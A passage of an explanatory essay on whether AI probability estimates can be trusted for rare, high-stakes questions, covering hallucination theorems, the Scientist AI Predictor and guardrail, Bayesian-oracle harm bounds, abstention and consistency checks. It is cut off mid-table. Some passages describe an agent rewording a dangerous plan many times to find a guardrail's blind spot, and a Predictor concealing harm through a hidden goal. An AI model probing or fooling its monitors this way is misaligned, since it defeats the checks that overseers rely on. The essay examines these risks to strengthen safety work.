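Calibration can even require a language model to state falsehoods about rare facts. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove this for a model that writes text without a prompt. They call such a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, the same probability of appearing in real text. The theorem is about arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as where a particular person ate lunch last Tuesday and what they had. To keep the setting as favourable as possible, they assume that each training document states at most one such fact and that all the stated facts are true.

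The argument has four steps:

1. Some facts are missing from the training data. Suppose that 20% of the documents state a fact that no other document states. Any document is equally likely to have come last, so the last one had about a 20% chance of stating something new. The next document has about the same chance. (This is known as the Good–Turing estimate.)
2. A calibrated model must therefore give a total probability of about 20% to statements that are not in its training data. It may treat many statements alike and give each the average probability of its group. But this moves very little probability to the known facts, because they are so few compared with all the plausible statements outside the data.
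3. The model cannot tell which of the unseen statements are true. For every true account of someone's lunch there are vast numbers of plausible false ones.
4. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to false statements.

In a simple version of the theorem, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

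where n is the number of training documents and miscalibration is measured from 0 to 1. With a million documents, a million possible falsehoods for every true fact and perfect calibration, a 20% share of facts seen once implies that at least 19% of the model's statements are false.

Kalai and Vempala show that the bound cannot be much higher in general by constructing a nearly calibrated model whose rate of false statements is at most the share of facts seen once. The model spreads that share of its probability evenly over all unseen statements and the rest evenly over the known facts. A model that only repeated its training data would make no false statements, but by the same inequality its miscalibration would have to be about 20%.

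Most of the errors are about rare facts. Suppose 99% of training documents state facts that appear many times, while 1% are about obscure matters, and half of those state a fact that appears only once. The bound for the whole model is then only about 0.5%. But if obscure matters make up the same share of the model's output as of its training data, about half of what it writes about them is false.

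Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) later extended the theorem in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to include prompts and the answer "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. They also argue that these errors persist through further training because most benchmarks reward guessing.

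Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that giving up calibration is not enough for a model to avoid falsehoods. Under similar assumptions, any model that gives substantial probability to statements outside its training data will very likely produce falsehoods, calibrated or not, and more training data alone does not remove the problem. A version of the two-worlds argument also applies to their analysis. Many different sources of text could have produced the same training data, so the data alone do not determine how many of a model's new statements are false. Like Kalai and Vempala, they therefore assume a probability distribution over possible sources.

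*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) examined how false statements, facts seen only once in training, and miscalibration are related in trained models. The effects varied so much in size between models and datasets that the researchers drew only qualitative conclusions.

The theorem does not apply to facts that follow from rules, such as whether one number is larger than another. It also does not imply that models will invent book titles, since most real titles appear many times in the training data. And it assumes that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others, which is false for statements about people with predictable habits.

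Most importantly for forecasting, the theorem concerns the statements a model generates, not the probabilities it gives when asked about them. A model could make up a birthday and then correctly put its chance of being right at about 1 in 365. That answer would be calibrated, but the model would have derived it from the number of days in a year, without knowing anything about the person. The strange laboratory proposal has no comparable list of equally likely outcomes from which to derive a probability.

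## What does the Scientist AI proposal promise about calibration?

Scientist AI would derive its probability for an unfamiliar experiment from theories about how the world works. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues divide the system into a world model, which generates causal theories to explain a body of data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Each theory is weighted by its Bayesian posterior probability, which is proportional to its prior probability (higher for simpler theories) times the probability it gave to the data. The answer to a question is the weighted average of the theories' answers.

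Suppose two theories about the strange laboratory proposal have survived the evidence. The first has a weight of 99% and puts the risk of harm at 0.1%. The second has a weight of 1% and puts it at 90%. The average is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.9 ≈ 0.01,

so the system would give a 1% probability of harm. Ordinary training can settle on a single theory that fits the data, which here would probably mean an answer of 0.1%. The Bayesian answer is ten times as high because it still takes the less likely theory into account.

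### The Predictor and the guardrail

The 2026 paper calls the trained system the Predictor. Its output Q(y | x) estimates the probability of statement y in context x. The target is Pₙ(y | x), the probability that follows from the prior and a fixed dataset of n observations. Nobody can compute Pₙ exactly, because that would mean summing over an enormous number of theories. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a training objective that is zero if Q equals Pₙ on every question and positive otherwise. The Predictor can answer immediately, or first generate intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and average over whether they are true.

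As the 2025 proposal points out, calibration alone would not make such a system trustworthy, because a system can be calibrated about the wrong thing. Suppose 90% of the safety forms for some type of experiment state that it is safe, but only 70% of the experiments are safe. A model that learns to predict the forms and gives "safe" a probability of 90% is perfectly calibrated about what people write, but its probability is 20 percentage points too high for actual safety. The 2026 design tries to prevent this by recording the form as "the laboratory stated that the experiment is safe". Whether the experiment is safe becomes a separate, unobserved variable, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability.

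The guardrail uses the Predictor's own estimates of harm. The 2025 version applies a threshold and can also block an action if harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety rules. The 2026 version withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a set amount or more compared with withholding it. An increase from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the log-odds by 0.69, as does an increase from one in a million to two in a million. The rule thus responds to ratios between small risks, which ECE mostly ignores. However, it treats these two increases alike, although the first adds a thousand times as much risk.

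### Epistemic caution

To limit confident falsehoods, Bengio and colleagues introduce a requirement that they call epistemic caution. The Predictor's answer to a question is a failure at level ρ, a number between 0 and 1, if

Q(y | x) < ρ/2 while Pₙ(y | x) > ρ, or Q(y | x) > 1 − ρ/2 while Pₙ(y | x) < 1 − ρ.

In words, the Predictor is nearly certain and the posterior is clearly less so. With ρ = 0.02, "nearly certain" means below 1% or above 99%:

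| Predictor's answer | Posterior | Failure at ρ = 0.02? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 40% | Yes |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | No, because the posterior is below 2% |
| 1.5% | 40% | No, because the answer is above 1% |
| 50% | 0.1% | No, because the answer is not confident |

Let λ be the distribution of questions that the system receives in use, and F(ρ) the set of questions on which it fails. The Predictor has epistemic caution if, for every ρ,

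λ(F(ρ)) → 0 as training continues.

Requiring this for every ρ makes the definition stricter than the table suggests. If the posterior is more than twice the Predictor's answer, the question counts as a failure for any ρ between twice the answer and the posterior. The second and third rows are therefore failures at other levels of ρ. But the guarantee applies to each level separately, and a smaller ρ may need more training.

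A Predictor can satisfy epistemic caution at every level by answering 50% to everything, just as a forecaster can achieve calibration by always stating the base rate. Bengio and colleagues avoid this weakness by also requiring an accurate Predictor to approach Pₙ and to interpret the statements as intended.

They prove epistemic caution from an assumption about convergence. If Qₜ is the Predictor after t steps of training, they assume that there is a tolerance δₜ that shrinks to zero, such that

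λ(|Qₜ − Pₙ| > δₜ) → 0.

The proof takes two steps:

1. On every question in F(ρ), the Predictor's answer and the posterior are more than ρ/2 apart, by definition.
2. After enough training, δₜ is smaller than ρ/2. Every failure is then among the questions on which the error exceeds δₜ, and by assumption their share goes to zero.

The proposition adds very little to this assumption, because if the Predictor's answers are close to the posterior on nearly all questions, they cannot be confidently far from it on many. The difficult part is showing that training converges, since a training objective with the right minimum does not ensure that training reaches it. The proof also doesn't establish how much training is needed to reduce the share of failing questions to a given level. The main contribution is the definition, which identifies a type of error that an average can hide and gives researchers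 a quantity to target.

### What a failing share of one in a million allows

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers a distribution of questions and that, after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on rare ones. If training reduced the share of questions it answers confidently but wrongly to one in a million, a service that answers a billion questions a day would still give about a thousand such answers daily.

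The failures could also be concentrated. If a class of questions has share s, a failing share of ε allows failures on up to

ε / s

of the questions in the class, the same ratio that limited multicalibration. For a rare class that makes up one question in 10,000, this is 1% of its questions. For a class that makes up one in a million, it is all of them. Some concentration seems likely, because familiar questions give training more opportunities to correct errors. Bengio and colleagues themselves compare the exceptions to well-established scientific theories that fail when experiments reach conditions nobody had tested.

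An agent that wants its plans approved could search for the failures. If it rewords a dangerous plan a million times, and the failures are scattered at random among the versions, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one version that the Predictor confidently misjudges. λ already includes whatever such an agent submits, so the agent's search makes the convergence assumption harder to believe. The 2026 paper leaves adversarial questions outside its scope.

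Evaluators would also struggle to measure the failing share. A failure is a disagreement with Pₙ, which nobody can compute for realistic questions. Evaluators can't identify failures from outcomes either, because outcomes depend on the world and not on what a Bayesian should have concluded from the data.

### From the posterior to the world

The Predictor's total error on a question has two parts:

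|Q − true probability| ≤ |Q − Pₙ| + |Pₙ − true probability|.

The first gap comes from limited computation. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to mapping mountains with only an altimeter. A searcher may get the shape of a known mountain slightly wrong or miss a whole mountain. The proposal suggests estimating the errors in shape and putting confidence intervals around the answers. To avoid missing a mountain, the system would be given all existing human theories, but it could still miss a better one that no human has proposed. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting uncertainty "computational" because more computing power reduces it.

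More computation does not close the second gap. In the laboratory example, the posterior is 1%, so a perfectly trained Predictor would output 1%. If the second theory is true, the real risk is 90%, and that output is 89 percentage points too low even though it meets the standard of epistemic caution. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees are relative to Pₙ, and that their theorems do not establish whether the data contain enough information for Pₙ to reflect the relevant hazards.

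The Scientist AI proposal makes several assumptions about how Pₙ relates to the world: at least one correct causal model exists in the system's language, every model in that language has some prior weight, the data become informative enough in the long run, and the mechanisms behind future events already operated in the past. The last assumption provides the connection between tested and untested questions that the two-worlds argument requires. It is plausible for biology, since a new pathogen obeys the same chemistry as an old one. However, it does not identify which known mechanisms the pathogen uses, and a finite dataset can favour the wrong answer.

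If the true theory has no prior weight, the posterior can keep swinging between near-certainty in one false theory and near-certainty in another. A forecaster might believe that a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, with equal prior weight on each, when the coin is in fact fair. After 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails, an ordinary result for a fair coin, the odds in favour of the 60% theory are 1.5¹⁰⁰ to one, or about 4 × 10¹⁷. If tails later lead by 100, the odds are just as extreme in the other direction, and these reversals continue however many flips the forecaster sees.

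Dawid's 1982 theorem implies that this forecaster is also certain of being well calibrated. Let pᵢ be the forecast for event i, and let Yᵢ be 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. If the forecaster's beliefs are correct, the expected value of Yᵢ − pᵢ is zero given everything that came before. The average of these differences over N forecasts then has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√N), which is 0.005 for 10,000 forecasts, and the average tends to zero as N grows. It also tends to zero over any infinite series of forecasts that a rule selects before the outcomes are known, such as all those near 60%. The forecaster must therefore expect to be calibrated on every such series. But the coin is fair, so it lands heads half the time whether the forecast was near 60% or near 40%, and the forecaster stays about ten points off.

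The statistician David Oakes replied in 1985 that no prior can guarantee calibration on every possible sequence of outcomes. The reason is similar to the rain game described earlier, in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. For any prior, one can construct a sequence that makes its forecasts miscalibrated.

Dawid's theorem does become informative about the real world if the true theory has a prior weight w above zero. Let E be the event that the forecaster is miscalibrated in the long run. The forecaster's probability for E is a weighted average over all the theories, so

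w × (true probability of E) ≤ forecaster's probability of E = 0,

and the true probability of E must also be zero. For the coin, even a tiny prior weight on "fair" would have been enough.

Scientist AI would also differ from Dawid's forecaster because its dataset stays fixed during a training run, whereas Dawid's forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast. Suppose the system receives a thousand proposals involving the same unfamiliar pathogen and gives each a 1% probability of harm. It reaches that figure by giving 99% weight to a theory in which the long-run rate of harm is 0.1% and 1% weight to a theory in which the rate is 90%, so the long-run rate is not 1% under either theory. If the system took account of the first harm, the weight of the second theory would rise to 90%, and its next answer would be 81%. Operators could make it do so by including earlier outcomes in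 each new question. Otherwise, the system would keep answering 1% until the next training run.

### Statements that never resolve

Calibration compares forecasts with outcomes, but many of the statements that Scientist AI would judge have no observable outcome. Bengio and colleagues give the intentions, thoughts and beliefs of agents as examples. A guardrail may have to estimate the probability that an AI agent is trying to deceive its users, and evaluators usually have no known answer to compare the estimate with. And if the guardrail blocks an action, nobody finds out whether the action would have caused harm, so consistent overestimates of risk could go unnoticed.

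The 2026 paper argues that there is still a correct answer for the Predictor to approximate. A statement such as "the posterior probability that this agent intends to deceive is below 5%" is a mathematical claim about the prior and the data, so it is true or false even if nobody ever learns what the agent intends. This answers the worry that the Predictor's target is undefined, but it does not help evaluators score the Predictor's answers.

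Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the Predictor's consistency by checking whether it responds sensibly to paraphrases, translations and contradictions. If it gives 70% to "the agent intends to deceive" and 60% to "the agent does not intend to deceive", at least one of those probabilities must be wrong. But answers of 1% and 99% would be consistent even if the agent did intend to deceive.

### Margins, abstention and coordinated errors

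Bengio and colleagues recommend safety margins to allow for errors in approximating the posterior. If the Predictor's answers are within 0.4 percentage points of Pₙ, a guardrail that must keep the posterior risk below 1% can accept only answers below 0.6%. This is a sensible protection against small errors, but a very low risk limit, such as 0.01%, is unusable unless the approximation error is below 0.01 percentage points. The margin also holds only with high probability, so it may fail on the same rare questions that cause failures of epistemic caution.

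The Scientist AI proposal also recommends withholding answers when uncertainty is large. This helps when the system can tell that it is uncertain, but not when it is confident in a falsehood. The proposal mentions a separate estimator of the error in the Predictor's risk estimates as a direction for future work. Its analysis also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which may be false in an emergency.

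Their main safety argument concerns a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor that conceals harm as if it had a hidden goal. The argument has three parts:

1. The harms in scope are unlikely to follow from a single mistaken prediction. They require many false judgments of safety that fit together, or extremely large errors.
2. Among Predictors with about the same training loss, only a small fraction have such a pattern of errors before training. Let R be the largest such fraction at any level of loss.
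3. Training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers, so it has no direct reason to favour the dangerous ones. Let C be the most by which training multiplies their share at any level of loss.

The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is then at most C × R. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the second part with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. In their example, seriously harming 100 users requires the guardrail to miss 100 critical moments in each user's conversations. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

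The argument gives good reason to think random errors won't add up to an elaborate plan. But errors on similar questions often have a common cause, as in the experiment where separately written programs failed together. A Predictor that doesn't recognise gradual emotional dependence as harmful could miss all 10,000 moments because of that one misconception. If one Predictor in a thousand had it, R would be at least 0.001. Bengio and colleagues say their theorem does not assume independence, and that such a systematic misunderstanding would count as dangerous and would have to be rare. They cannot compute R or C for a real system. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them would not prove the claim.

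The theorem also measures danger by the harm that the posterior Pₙ predicts, so it does not cover hazards that Pₙ fails to predict. The guardrail's limit on the risk from each answer does not automatically limit the total risk either. If a thousand answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01 and the effects add up, the odds grow by a factor of about 22,000, raising a risk of one in a million to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the safety of the whole sequence under Pₙ as a separate assumption that developers would have to check.

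The safety argument does not cover isolated honest mistakes. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement by the nonprofit developing Scientist AI, likewise describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions and does not by itself cover such mistakes. This limit is reasonable for an argument about hidden goals, but one such mistake about the strange laboratory proposal could kill people. The Predictor could answer 1% because the data are misleading or the approximation is poor, without any coordinated error.

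### Consulting every plausible theory

A different kind of guarantee might cover that case. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2024) compares the problem to a committee of wise people who each have a theory about the world. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. The majority may outvote that person, so the average opinion can be dangerously wrong. But the highest risk any member predicts is at least as high as the risk the right member predicts. In the laboratory example, the average is 1% and the highest prediction is 90%.

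The committee can't include every conceivable theory, since some theory predicts disaster from any action. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior weight and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. Let w be the prior weight of the true theory, and δ the probability of failure that the developers accept. If

α < δ × w,

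then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the set always contains the true theory, and

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm in the set

for every question, at all times. With a prior weight of 0.01 and a failure probability of 0.05, α must be below 0.0005.

The proof shows that the true theory's posterior weight is unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value. It uses the quantity 1 / (posterior weight of the true theory), which starts at 1/0.01 = 100. When the true theory generates the data, this quantity does not increase on average, like a player's money in a fair or unfavourable game. The player has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting amount by 20, so the quantity has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 2,000, which corresponds to a posterior weight of 0.0005.

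This guarantee is stronger than epistemic caution in one respect, because the 5% refers to the chance of misleading data, not to a share of the questions. Unless the data are misleading, the bound holds for every question, including novel ones, but if they are, it may fail on many questions at once. The result does not contradict the earlier impossibility theorems, because it assumes that the true theory is on a countable list and has positive prior weight. In the two-worlds problem, where harm is impossible under one plausible theory and certain under another, the bound is 100% and the guardrail blocks the action, which is the only safe response.

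The drawback of the bound is excess caution. A wrong theory with a weight of 0.06% that puts the risk of a harmless action at 50% adds only 0.03 percentage points to the average, but it raises the bound to 50%. With α = 0.0005 and a leading theory that has half of the total weight, about 1,000 theories could belong to the set, and any of them could block an action. A simpler version of the bound doesn't require finding the set. It takes the largest product of posterior weight and probability of harm among all theories and divides it by δ × w, which here means multiplying by 2,000. For the laboratory proposal, the leading theory alone would give 0.99 × 0.001 × 2,000 ≈ 2, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1.

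Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simulated game with ten actions and 1,024 possible theories about their rewards. A reward above a certain limit caused an explosion, so the most rewarding actions were also the most dangerous. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 moves for each setting. When α was near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare and rewards were low. When α was near 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the ordinary posterior average. Because all the theories had equal prior weight, a 95% guarantee would have required α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005.

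For larger values of α, the bound was at least as high as the true risk considerably more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true risk of 50%, large values of α usually gave a bound that was too low. The good overall rate came from the less dangerous actions, so here too an average over all cases hid errors on the ones that mattered most.

A prior weight of 0.01 is also generous. In the 2025 proposal, each additional bit needed to describe a theory halves its prior probability, so a weight of 0.01 corresponds to fewer than seven bits, less than a single character of ordinary text. A true theory that takes 1,000 bits to describe would have a prior weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α would have to be even smaller, so the set could include an enormous number of theories. Developers could start the calculation after collecting some data and use the posterior as the new prior.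 If the true theory's weight had reached 0.01, the figures above would apply from then on, but developers would have to assume that it had, because they don't know which theory is true.

The method has an advantage when records of harm may be unreliable. As long as the recording works, "harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" fit the data equally well, and more data will not distinguish them. If α is small enough, the set will very probably contain both theories. The guardrail can then block an action that would cause harm and also prevent anyone from recording it, even if this has never happened before.

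All of these results assume exact posterior weights. Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation errors as an open problem, and the danger that an agent might learn to exploit them as another. They also note that finding the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior. If the search misses the only theory that predicts harm from the laboratory proposal, the computed bound could be as low as 0.1%.

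## What else could justify trust in a single rare answer?

A laboratory given a 1% estimate of the probability that its strange proposal will cause harm can do more than believe or ignore the number. The model could decline to answer, or report how limited its information about such cases is. The laboratory could ask related questions and compare the answers, look for a claim it can verify itself, or require a much lower probability before going ahead. Most of these options help, but several also depend on averages.

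### Declining to answer

A system that can decline to answer has what statisticians call a reject option. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, who derived rules for weighing the harm of errors against the harm of declining. For example, if a wrong answer is ten times as bad as no answer, the model should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 10%.

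Such a system's coverage is the share of questions it answers, and its selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Lower coverage usually means lower risk, because the model declines the questions it is least sure about. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first answers only 0.05% of all questions wrongly, compared with 8% for the second, but it also answers fewer than 5% correctly, compared with 72%. To show which model is better at declining, the comparison would have to hold coverage fixed, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only its most confident 5%.

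Training can improve a model's answers while making it harder to tell which ones to withhold. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, training three models for accuracy raised their share of correct answers by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points but often weakened the models' own confidence signals. A small classifier that reads a model's internal activations still separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well once it was refitted after training. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that included some with false premises or unknown answers, and found that fine-tuning for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found signs inside reasoning models that they can recognise unsolvable problems, though they often answer them anyway.

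Selective risk is an average over the answered questions, so a rare class hardly affects it. If the class makes up a share s of all questions, it can add at most s divided by the coverage to the selective risk. With a share of one in 10,000 and a coverage of 80%, that is 0.0125 percentage points, even if the model answers every question in the class incorrectly.

Abstention would still protect the rare class if the model were reliably uncertain about it. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested small language models that choose among fixed options. They trained a score to predict the models' errors and used a threshold on it to decide when the models should answer. The threshold was meant to keep the error rate among answers below 10%, with a guarantee for questions like those used to set it. In 27 tests per model on altered or unfamiliar questions, the error rate exceeded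 10% in five tests for the smaller model and three for the larger one. When the threshold was applied to the models' highest option probability instead, the error rate exceeded 10% in 15 and five tests, respectively.

Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for kinds of shift that the calibration data do not cover. On bank customers' requests and financial news, 30% to 60% of the smaller model's decisions were wrong even among the 5% in which it was most confident. Measures of how much a question differed from the familiar data predicted errors barely better than chance, so declining unfamiliar-looking questions would not have solved the problem. Some unfamiliar questions were easy, and the models gave confident wrong answers to some that looked familiar.

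Lin and colleagues argue that a confidence score at the end of an agent's long task comes too late, and that the agent needs to determine during the task whether stopping or asking for help would change the outcome.

### Measuring ignorance with pairs of answers

A forecaster may say 50% because they know a coin is fair, or because they can't tell which way it is biased. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) distinguish these cases in *Experts Don't Cheat* by collecting two independent answers to each question. They train a model to predict the first answer, then to predict the second after seeing the first. A model that already has the true probabilities gains nothing from seeing the first answer, so if its prediction of the second improves, it was missing something, just as a student who gains from copying a neighbour's answer didn't already know it.

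Suppose a forecaster says 50% for every coin in a box because it cannot tell the coins apart, and someone tosses each coin twice:

| Coins in the box | First toss heads | Both tosses heads | Second heads, given first heads | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fair | 50% | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| Half land heads 90% of the time, half 10% | 50% | 41% | 82% | 0.16 |
| Half always land heads, half never | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0.25 |

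The last column is

V = P(first heads) × [P(second heads | first heads) − P(first heads)],

which equals the variance of the true probabilities among coins that the forecaster cannot tell apart. In the second box, V is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, or 0.4², and every coin's true probability is indeed 40 points from the forecast. V is the grouping loss from the earlier cancer example, measured here for one group of coins. Single tosses come up heads half the time in all three boxes, so they cannot distinguish them. Johnson and colleagues point out that Barber's impossibility result, which concerns data with one answer per question, does not apply to pairs.

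A forecaster is second-order calibrated if its stated probability and its stated V are both correct for the groups of cases it treats alike. Johnson and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs of answers. In one experiment, they trained networks to predict how people label ambiguous images. Their best network predicted an average squared error of 0.054, and the actual error was 0.052. The disagreement among eight separately trained networks, a common measure of ignorance, predicted an error of 0.014 when the actual error was 0.053.

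They also trained a model to imitate experts crossing a frozen lake with one unsafe patch. The experts could always see the patch, but the model could see it only half the time. When the patch was hidden, the method rejected routes across the lake and kept those that went around it. A guardrail should behave the same way, although this model had trained on many examples of the unsafe patch.

With a perfectly calibrated pair predictor, the true probability is within √(V/β) of the forecast in at least a share 1 − β of cases, so the guarantee again covers most cases but not every case. In the earlier example, 100,000 actions had a stated risk of 1%, but 100 of them had a true risk of 40%. If operators could somehow carry out each action twice, a first harm would raise the probability of a second from 1% to only 2.5%. V would be about 0.00015, and the 95% interval would run from 0 to about 6.5%.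 All 100 dangerous actions would fall outside that interval, which is consistent with the guarantee because they make up only 0.1% of the cases.

*Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes a stricter requirement, that forecasts be calibrated for each combination of probability and stated uncertainty. Forecasts with the same probability but different stated uncertainty can be correct on average as a group but wrong when considered separately. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the forecaster adds a little random noise to its outputs, the second-order calibration error can be estimated from n pairs with an uncertainty that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. This error is also an average over all cases.

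The biggest obstacle is that many questions have only one answer. In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) give the example of health outcomes, which occur once per patient. Two doctors can judge the same X-ray, but a model trained on their judgements learns how doctors judge X-rays. If most doctors share a mistaken belief, the paired judgements will agree and the model will seem well informed. For the strange proposal, the laboratory needs to predict even the first outcome before going ahead.

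### Checking answers against each other

Some errors can be detected without knowing any outcomes. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for answers that could not all be right. They found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations to equivalent positions, and that an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the criminal record.

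Suppose a forecaster gives probability p to harm and q to no harm, and the true probability of harm is a. Whatever a is,

|p − a| + |q − (1 − a)| ≥ |p + q − 1|.

If the answers are 70% and 60%, the right side is 30 points, so at least one answer is off by 15 points or more. This conclusion applies to the user's own question and requires no test set or assumptions about similar questions. But it gives only a minimum error, which is zero when the answers add up to 100%.

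*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures inconsistency by the profit it would guarantee to someone betting against the forecaster. For example, a forecaster might give each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. A bettor could sell it a ticket on each party that pays $1 if that party wins, collect $1.20 for the two, and pay out at most $1. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the check on a statement and its negation for more than half of the question pairs. A pair failed if its answers were at least about as inconsistent as 50% and 60%.

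Newer systems also fail such checks. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration: Do a Typed-Decision Model's Probabilities Obey the Probability Axioms?*, tested Jev, a model built to output probabilities for automated decisions. Its probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should add up to 100%, but the total was off by 6.4 points on average. For Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model, the average error was 12 points when it stated its probabilities in text and 29 points when the researchers read them from the probabilities of its first output word. With the second method, Qwen rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, so a guardrail's verdict could depend on how the question was worded. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) found that models changed their answer in only 29% to 63% of cases when researchers negated questions the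 models had answered correctly.

The link between consistency and accuracy depends on which consistency rule is tested. Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters' inconsistency with their Brier scores on two sets of questions. For the rule P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B), the correlations were 0.92 and 0.71, so forecasters that broke the rule more badly tended to forecast worse. For the negation rule, P(A) + P(not A) = 1, the correlation was 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other. Adjusting one model's forecasts to make them more consistent did not reliably make them more accurate.

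Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success with a forecaster based on GPT-5.1. They trained a second model to revise related forecasts together, using the reasoning behind each one. This model reduced inconsistencies by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. When it couldn't see the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. A language model that reconciled the forecasts without this training removed every inconsistency but worsened the Brier score by 4%. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from reconsidering the evidence, and an inconsistency is a useful prompt to do so.

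A perfectly consistent forecaster can still be badly wrong. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the checks for negation and paraphrase. More realistically, a forecaster might give the strange proposal a 1% chance of harming anyone, a 0.2% chance of harming at least ten people and a 0.05% chance of harming at least a hundred. These numbers are consistent, but so are 40%, 10% and 2%. An exact Bayesian posterior passes every such check even if its prior leaves out the true theory.

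### Answers that someone can verify

Calibration matters less when a user can check the answer itself. If a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a proof checker can test whether each step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. Once the checker accepts the proof, the user has the same reason to trust it whether the model's stated confidence was 30% or 95%.

ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, which was so overconfident about the open conjectures, often mistook a partial argument for a full proof. A proof checker would reject the incomplete proof, so overconfidence would waste effort but not produce a false theorem. The user still has to trust the checker and confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. This second condition is the difficult one for the laboratory, because a proof might show that a virus cannot escape from a mathematical model of the building, but only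 measurements can show whether the model describes the real building.

The check should also be independent of the model, because a model that has learned a misconception may well mark an answer based on it as correct. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares self-verification, in which models check their own answers, with a simple confidence score based on word probabilities. On a science benchmark, self-verification reduced Qwen-7B's error rate at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1%. On a benchmark about common misconceptions, it reduced the rate only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and it made two other models worse.

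A cheap experiment can provide a more independent check. In the previous section, one theory with a weight of 99% put the proposal's risk at 0.1%, and another with a weight of 1% put it at 90%. Suppose the dangerous theory implies that one of the pathogen's proteins attaches to human cells, while the other theory implies that it does not. The laboratory can test this safely with an isolated copy of the protein, and the test gives the correct result 95% of the time. The table also shows a second analyst, who starts by giving the dangerous theory a weight of 10%:

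| Initial weight of the dangerous theory | Risk before the test | Risk if the protein does not attach | Risk if it attaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.15% | 15% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 0.62% | 61% |

Before the test, the analysts' estimates are eight points apart. After a reassuring result, they are only half a point apart, so it matters much less who had the better initial estimate. They still differ by a factor of four, which could matter if the possible harm is enormous. The test also helps only with dangers that someone has thought of, because the laboratory can't derive a prediction to test from an unknown mechanism.

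### Margins for unknown error

A guardrail can allow for errors in its risk estimates by blocking actions at a lower stated risk than it would if the estimates were exact. Suppose, as before, that blocking an action means a loss of 20 units and a harm means a loss of 1,000. With exact probabilities, the guardrail should block actions with a risk above 20/1,000, or 2%. If the estimates may be up to k times too low, it should block actions with a stated risk above 2%/k.

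Imagine 10,000 proposals with these stated risks and outcomes:

| Stated risk | Proposals | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 8,000 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 1,500 | 3 |
| 1% | 400 | 16 |
| 5% | 100 | 10 |

The choice of margin then has the following effects:

| Allowance for error | Blocks above | Harms missed | Harmless proposals blocked | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 21 | 90 | 23,000 |
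| 4 times | 0.5% | 5 | 474 | 15,000 |
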